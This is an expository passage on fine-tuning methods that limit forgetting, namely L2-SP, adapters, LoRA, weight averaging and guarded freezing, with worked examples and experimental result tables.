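Ordinary weight decay pulls every weight towards zero. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, argue that zero is the wrong reference point for a pre-trained network. Their penalty, L2-SP (SP for "starting point"), pulls the backbone towards its pre-trained values B₀ and only the new head v towards zero:

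(λ/2) · |B − B₀|² + (μ/2) · |v|²

A single weight b shows the difference. Suppose the target data would prefer the value b*, and s measures how strongly the data constrain this weight, so that the training error is (s/2)(b − b*)². Training then ends at

Weight decay: b = s·b* / (s + λ)  
L2-SP: b = (s·b* + λ·b₀) / (s + λ)

With b₀ = 1, b* = 1.2 and λ = 0.1, the results are:

| How strongly the data constrain the weight (s) | Weight decay | L2-SP |
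|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

If the target data don't constrain a weight, weight decay eventually shrinks it to zero, while L2-SP keeps it at its pre-trained value. In practice the shrinking may be slow. Li and colleagues trained for 9,000 steps with an initial learning rate of 0.01 and momentum, which makes each step about ten times as effective. Over a schedule like that, a decay strength of 0.0001 shrinks an unconstrained weight by about 6%, while a strength of 0.01 removes almost all of it.

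Li and colleagues tested L2-SP and its variants on ResNets pre-trained on objects or scenes and adapted to general objects, indoor scenes and dog breeds. Every penalty that referred to the starting weights outperformed both weight decay and freezing the first layers. One variant penalises absolute differences, which leaves some weights exactly at their old values. Another sets a separate penalty strength for each weight using the *Fisher information*, an estimate of how much the source task depends on that weight. *Elastic weight consolidation*, an older method against forgetting, uses the same idea. Li and colleagues recommended the plain squared version, L2-SP, as a baseline. They were interested in accuracy on the new task, so they argued for L2-SP because it improved fit, not because it retained old abilities.

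The penalty can differ between layers. *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021) pulls some pre-trained layers towards their original values and others towards zero, and searches over these choices together with separate learning rates for the lower layers.

### Training only biases or normalisation layers

A layer computes Wx + c, where c is a list of constants called biases. *Bias-only tuning* trains c and freezes W. For a 4096×4096 matrix, that leaves 4,096 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. However, many recent language models have no biases to train.

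*Normalisation-only tuning* trains the normalisation layers, which in a transformer compute

scale × (z − mean) / spread + shift

for each feature z. The mean and spread come from the current input, and training adjusts the scale and shift. A mid-sized image transformer with 768 features and 12 blocks has about 38,000 of these numbers, or 0.04% of its parameters.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the learned scales are often the wrong size because a small training set misrepresents the target data. After training, they multiply all the scales by one factor. The best factor raised accuracy in 73% of 1,815 small simulations, and the average gain in those was 2.4 points. This factor tended to be below 1 for in-distribution data and above 1 for shifted data. They picked it by its accuracy on the target data, so the gain is an upper limit.

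Training few parameters does not guarantee that a network keeps its abilities. Aguilar adapted a small convolutional network from CIFAR-100's photographs to photographed house numbers, repeating a published comparison:

| What was trained | New task | Old task |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 34.8% | 62.8% |
| Normalisation layers only | 83.1% | 6.1% |
| All weights, with elastic weight consolidation | 93.7% | 6.1% |
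| All weights | 93.7% | 6.0% |

Normalisation-only tuning lost as much of the old task as full fine-tuning did, and learned less of the new one. This is probably because the same scale and shift apply to every input, so adjusting them for house numbers also alters the features of every photograph. Elastic weight consolidation's failure may depend on its penalty strength, since each method ran at the settings that did best on validation data.

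### Adapters

An *adapter* is a small new network inserted after an existing layer. It compresses the layer's output h to m numbers, applies a non-linear function φ and expands the result again:

h + U φ(Dh)

If h has 4,096 features and m is 16, D and U together have 131,072 weights. The original weights stay fixed, so removing the adapter restores the old network exactly. Forgetting therefore matters only when the same network must handle both old and new inputs that aren't labelled as old or new.

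Aguilar tested that case by training a small DINOv3 with an adapter to recognise objects from 3D point clouds, then evaluating it on ordinary images with the adapter still active. Aguilar set the learning rate to ten times its usual value to provoke forgetting.

| Method | Point clouds | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.728 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.871 | 0.025 |
| Adapter after each feedforward step | 0.875 | 0.373 |
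| Extra neurons in each feedforward step, backbone frozen | 0.868 | 0.725 |

All three methods learned the new task equally well. The adapter retained about half of the image accuracy, because images also pass through it and are changed by it. The extra neurons, which widened each feedforward layer by 10%, retained nearly all of it with about the same number of added parameters. Why they interfered so much less is unclear. Both results come from only four runs on one backbone.

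### LoRA

LoRA leaves each chosen weight matrix W in place and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + γBA

If W is a d×k matrix, A is r×k and B is d×r, where the rank r is small. The scaling factor γ is fixed. B starts at zero, so training begins with exactly the pre-trained network. A 4096×4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B have 65,536 weights each, for a total of 131,072, or 0.8% of the full matrix's count. At rank 256 the share is 12.5%.

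The added term depends on only r combinations of the input and can change the output in only r directions. This restricts the directions in which the weights can change but not how far they can move, which explains how LoRA could move CLIP's weights further than full fine-tuning did in Luo and colleagues' few-shot experiments. After training, γBA can be added into W, so the adapted network runs at the original speed.

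#### Learning less and forgetting less

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, on programming and mathematics, using either up to 20 billion tokens (pieces of words) of raw text or questions with answers. They searched over learning rates for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They measured new skills with standard tests of writing programs and solving school mathematics problems, and general ability with the average score on three tests of common sense and science.

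| Training data | New skill, LoRA | New skill, full | General score, LoRA | General score, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 0.224 | 0.263 | 0.617 | 0.545 |
| Code, questions and answers | 0.498 | 0.497 | 0.509 (rank 64) | 0.414 |
| Mathematics, raw text | 0.203 | 0.293 | 0.616 | 0.613 |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 0.634 | 0.642 | 0.567 | 0.559 |

The LoRA results are for rank 256 unless marked otherwise. The new-skill scores are each method's best, while the general scores come from late in training, so the scores in a row do not always come from the same model.

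LoRA learned clearly less than full fine-tuning from raw text. It matched full fine-tuning on questions and answers, though for code it needed a high rank to do so. Rank 16 scored only 0.358 and rank 64 only 0.417. LoRA forgot much less than full fine-tuning when trained on code, but almost as much when trained on mathematics. The mathematical web pages are mostly English prose, so even full fine-tuning on them disturbed the model's general abilities less than training on code did.

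A model usually forgets less when training changes it less, so Biderman and colleagues also compared forgetting at equal levels of learning. The trade-off was better with LoRA for code and with full fine-tuning for mathematics. Weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) did not reduce forgetting on the code questions, but LoRA at rank 256 reduced it and learned as much.

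They looked for the cause of the shortfall on raw text by examining how full fine-tuning had changed the weights. The change in a typical weight matrix had a rank 10 to 100 times that of a usual LoRA update. A low-rank solution might still exist, but full fine-tuning does not find one.

#### When LoRA equals full fine-tuning

*LoRA Without Regret*, a study from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA learns as fast as full fine-tuning and reaches the same final loss on instruction and reasoning datasets of ordinary size. The researchers tried ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in every condition. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning, similar to the ratio Biderman and colleagues had found.

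Both studies found that LoRA falls behind on very large datasets, so they agree more than their titles suggest. Thinking Machines' explanation is that an adapter with too few weights lacks the capacity to store what the data contain. A rough calculation for Biderman and colleagues' results fits this explanation well. A rank-256 adapter on all layers of an eight-billion-parameter model has about 700 million weights, far more than the 73 million tokens of programming questions and far fewer than the 20 billion tokens of raw code. A rank-16 adapter has about 44 million weights, fewer than the question tokens, and it did fall short on the questions.

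LoRA's capacity matters least in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for its answers. Rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems. If each answer supplies about one bit of information (right or wrong), 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide 320,000 bits, or about 0.1 bits for each of the rank-1 adapter's three million weights.

Thinking Machines list other conditions for LoRA to match full fine-tuning. The adapters have to cover the feedforward layers, since adapting only the attention layers did worse even with the same number of weights. LoRA's fit also worsened more than full fine-tuning's when each update averaged over many examples. They measured only fit, so their result does not cover retained abilities.

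Several 2026 studies confirm that the results of many comparisons between methods depend on the learning rate. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, full fine-tuning scored 2 to 3 points higher than LoRA at classifying unsafe prompts when both used conventional rates. When the same search chose both rates, the two methods were equivalent on the encoder, within a margin fixed in advance, but the search did not cover the decoder. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) found that LoRA's average score on a group of language tasks rose from 55.2 at the lowest rate tried to 79.7 at 0.0001. Only one of the many LoRA variants in that study had a clearly higher peak, at 81.4. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) also found that LoRA and its variants perform alike once the rate is tuned.

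#### Forgetting with LoRA

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning when both fitted the new task equally well. At high learning rates, however, LoRA forgot more. The study links this to *intruder dimensions*, strong new directions in the weight matrices that are nearly unrelated to any in the pre-trained network. They became common at high rates, so choosing a rate only for its score on the new task may weaken old abilities.

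LoRA can be combined with a penalty for moving away from the original model. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) shows that plain LoRA substantially lowered performance on the source tasks. Its method penalises changes to the added weights, most heavily where an estimate from related data indicates that the source tasks are sensitive to them. This penalty, which is similar to the Fisher-weighted form of L2-SP, recovered about 4 points on the source tasks. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting further but made learning slower or less complete.

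### Averaging old and new weights

A practitioner can also fine-tune without restraint and move part of the way back afterwards. Wortsman and colleagues call this WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning). With w₀ for the original weights, w₁ for the fine-tuned ones and a for the mixing weight, the final network uses

w = (1 − a) · w₀ + a · w₁

Setting a = 0 gives the original network, and setting a = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Trying values in between requires no retraining, and each value gives a single network that runs at the usual speed.

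When only a linear head has changed, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two networks' outputs, and the effect on squared error is exact:

error(a) = (1 − a) · e₀ + a · e₁ − a(1 − a) · D

Here e₀ and e₁ are the errors of the original and fine-tuned networks, and D is the average squared difference between their predictions. Without the last term, the mixture's error would lie on a straight line between e₀ and e₁. The last term lowers the error whenever the networks disagree. Suppose the original network has an error of 0.20 on both in-distribution and shifted examples, and fine-tuning lowers the in-distribution error to 0.10 but raises the shifted error to 0.30. Suppose also that D is 0.12 on in-distribution examples and 0.24 on shifted ones.

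| Mixing weight a | In-distribution error | Shifted error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.25 | 0.153 | 0.180 |
| 0.5 | 0.120 | 0.190 |
| 0.75 | 0.103 | 0.230 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 0.100 | 0.300 |

Halfway along, the mixture keeps most of the in-distribution gain and has a lower shifted error than either network.

Deep networks followed the same kind of curve in Wortsman and colleagues' experiments. Without further training, a large CLIP model scored 76.2% on ImageNet and averaged 73.3% on five shifted versions of it. Training a linear head on ImageNet raised ImageNet accuracy to 85.4% but lowered the shifted average to 71.8%, even though the backbone was frozen. Fine-tuning the whole network and mixing its weights with the original ones at a = 0.5 gained 4 to 6 points over earlier methods on the shifted images and 1.6 points on ImageNet. On six more shifted datasets, including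 satellite images, wildlife photographs and video frames, mixing improved on the fine-tuned network by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lowered accuracy on the original data by at most 0.3 points. Setting a to 0.5 was close to optimal in most experiments, which makes it a reasonable choice when no shifted examples are available for testing.

Averaging the weights of two deep networks works only if the networks share part of their training history. If they were trained separately from random weights, their average typically does no better than an untrained network. The original network also needs a usable head. CLIP's head can be built from the class names, but a new output layer is untrained, so a practitioner would first have to train a probe, as in LP-FT.

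#### Language models

In *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025) applied averaging to three language models that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They also tried two penalties during training, ordinary weight decay and a penalty on distance from the pre-trained weights, as in L2-SP. GPT-4 graded the models' answers to 80 questions on a scale from 1 to 10.

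| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 5.68 | 6.57 | 6.52 |
| Pull towards zero | 5.84 | 6.81 | 6.59 |
| Pull towards the pre-trained weights | 5.78 | 6.68 | 6.65 |
| Pull towards zero, then averaging | 5.96 | 7.10 | 6.83 |
| Pull towards the pre-trained weights, then averaging | 5.85 | 6.84 | 6.89 |

Averaging improved scores even on the task the models were trained for, so the models had evidently adapted too far. Combined with the better penalty, it beat plain fine-tuning by 0.28 to 0.53 points. At a given instruction score, averaged models also scored higher on general knowledge and common sense, especially when more than half the weight was on the fine-tuned model. Pulling towards the pre-trained weights beat pulling towards zero only on Gemma, which weakens the case for L2-SP on language models. With 80 questions and one automatic judge,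 though, differences of a tenth of a point are weak evidence.

Hao and colleagues use linear regression to explain the gain. The pre-trained model misses what is specific to the new task, the fine-tuned model has fit noise in its training data, and averaging their weights balances the two errors. Early stopping helped for the same reason in the earlier regression example, but gradient descent only approximately follows the straight line between the old and new weights, while the averaged weights lie exactly on it.

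*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports a related benefit from mixing pre-trained weights into a model fine-tuned on mathematics problems. As fine-tuning continues, the model's first answer improves but its repeated attempts become more alike. Mixing kept both the accuracy and the variety, and reinforcement learning starting from the mixed model reached a higher score with less data.

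### Choosing which weights to freeze

The output of a frozen layer can still change. If the layer multiplies its input h by W, and training elsewhere in the network changes the input to h + Δh, the output changes by WΔh. Drifting batch normalisation statistics also change the output, even if no trained weight changes.

Aguilar tested how much connections from trainable neurons into frozen ones matter in the network adapted to house numbers. Each run froze 70% of the neurons, chosen by how much they contribute to the next layer, and trained the rest on the new task. Accuracy on the old task fell to 5.6% when the trainable neurons could still feed into the frozen ones, but stayed at 57.3% when those connections were cut. Accuracy on the new task was about 81% in both cases. Aguilar restored the old head and the old batch normalisation statistics before testing the old task, so neither accounts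 for the gap.

Isolation also requires freezing the right neurons, and enough of them. With 70% of neurons frozen at random and the same connections cut, the network kept only 8.7%, presumably because the chosen neurons could not do the old task by themselves. With only 40% frozen, even a well-chosen, isolated group kept 18.5%. Full fine-tuning at a twentieth of the learning rate kept 32.6% without selecting neurons or cutting connections.

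A transformer cannot easily be cut this way, since every block reads from and adds to the same running vector. In a language model with some feedforward neurons frozen, attention layers caused about half of the change in those neurons' inputs, and trainable feedforward neurons caused about a quarter. Nearly all the rest came from the frozen neurons, whose outputs changed because their inputs did.

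Aguilar's method for transformers, part of what the paper calls *guarded freezing*, therefore freezes all attention weights and then picks the feedforward weights whose movement would disturb the network most. Changing the weight from input j to output i by a small amount δ changes that output by δxⱼ. The score for the weight is

(average of xⱼ²) × (squared effect of output i on the layer's result)

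Weights with the highest scores stay fixed. Computing the scores takes one pass over 12 short prompts and requires no labels or gradients. These are the results on Qwen3-1.7B, averaged over nine runs, with the invented facts as the new task:

| What stays fixed | Learning rate | Old tasks | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (pre-trained model) | – | 0.577 | – |
| Nothing | 0.0001 | 0.263 | 0.988 |
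| Nothing | 0.00005 | 0.405 | 0.990 |
| Attention | 0.0001 | 0.356 | 0.990 |
| Attention and a random 35% of feedforward weights | 0.0001 | 0.426 | 0.994 |
| Attention and the 35% with the highest scores | 0.0001 | 0.502 | 0.990 |
| Attention and the 35% with the highest Fisher information | 0.0001 | 0.511 | 0.989 |
| All original weights (LoRA) | 0.0001 | 0.513 | 0.990 |

Selective freezing recovered about three quarters of the loss without reducing learning. Choosing which weights to freeze, rather than freezing the same number at random, accounted for 0.076 of the gain. The older Fisher score did equally well within the margin of error, though it needs gradients. LoRA also did as well here, but at five times the learning rate it learned only 16% of the facts and its old-task score dropped to about 0.24.

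The LoRA comparison is imperfect because the runs stored their weights differently. LoRA used ordinary bf16, a 16-bit format that can freeze weights by accident. Near 0.04, bf16 can represent only numbers about 0.00024 apart, so an update of 0.0001 rounds back to the old value. Aguilar estimates that at this learning rate rounding would cancel typical updates to 35% of the model's feedforward weights, the source of the 35% budget. The freezing runs used a version with random rounding, which avoids this. On another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, where both methods used ordinary bf16, selective freezing kept 0.625 and LoRA 0.572, with nearly equal learning.

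Careful selection helps less when there is little forgetting to prevent. Choosing feedforward weights by the scores, rather than at random, recovered roughly a third of the loss that remained after freezing attention. On Qwen3-1.7B at the lower learning rate of 0.00005, this gain was 0.028, too small to distinguish from chance by Aguilar's criterion. In the point-cloud experiment, selection raised image accuracy from 0.187 to 0.440 at the very high learning rate, but at three times the usual rate it gained only 0.009 over random selection, with a standard error of 0.010.
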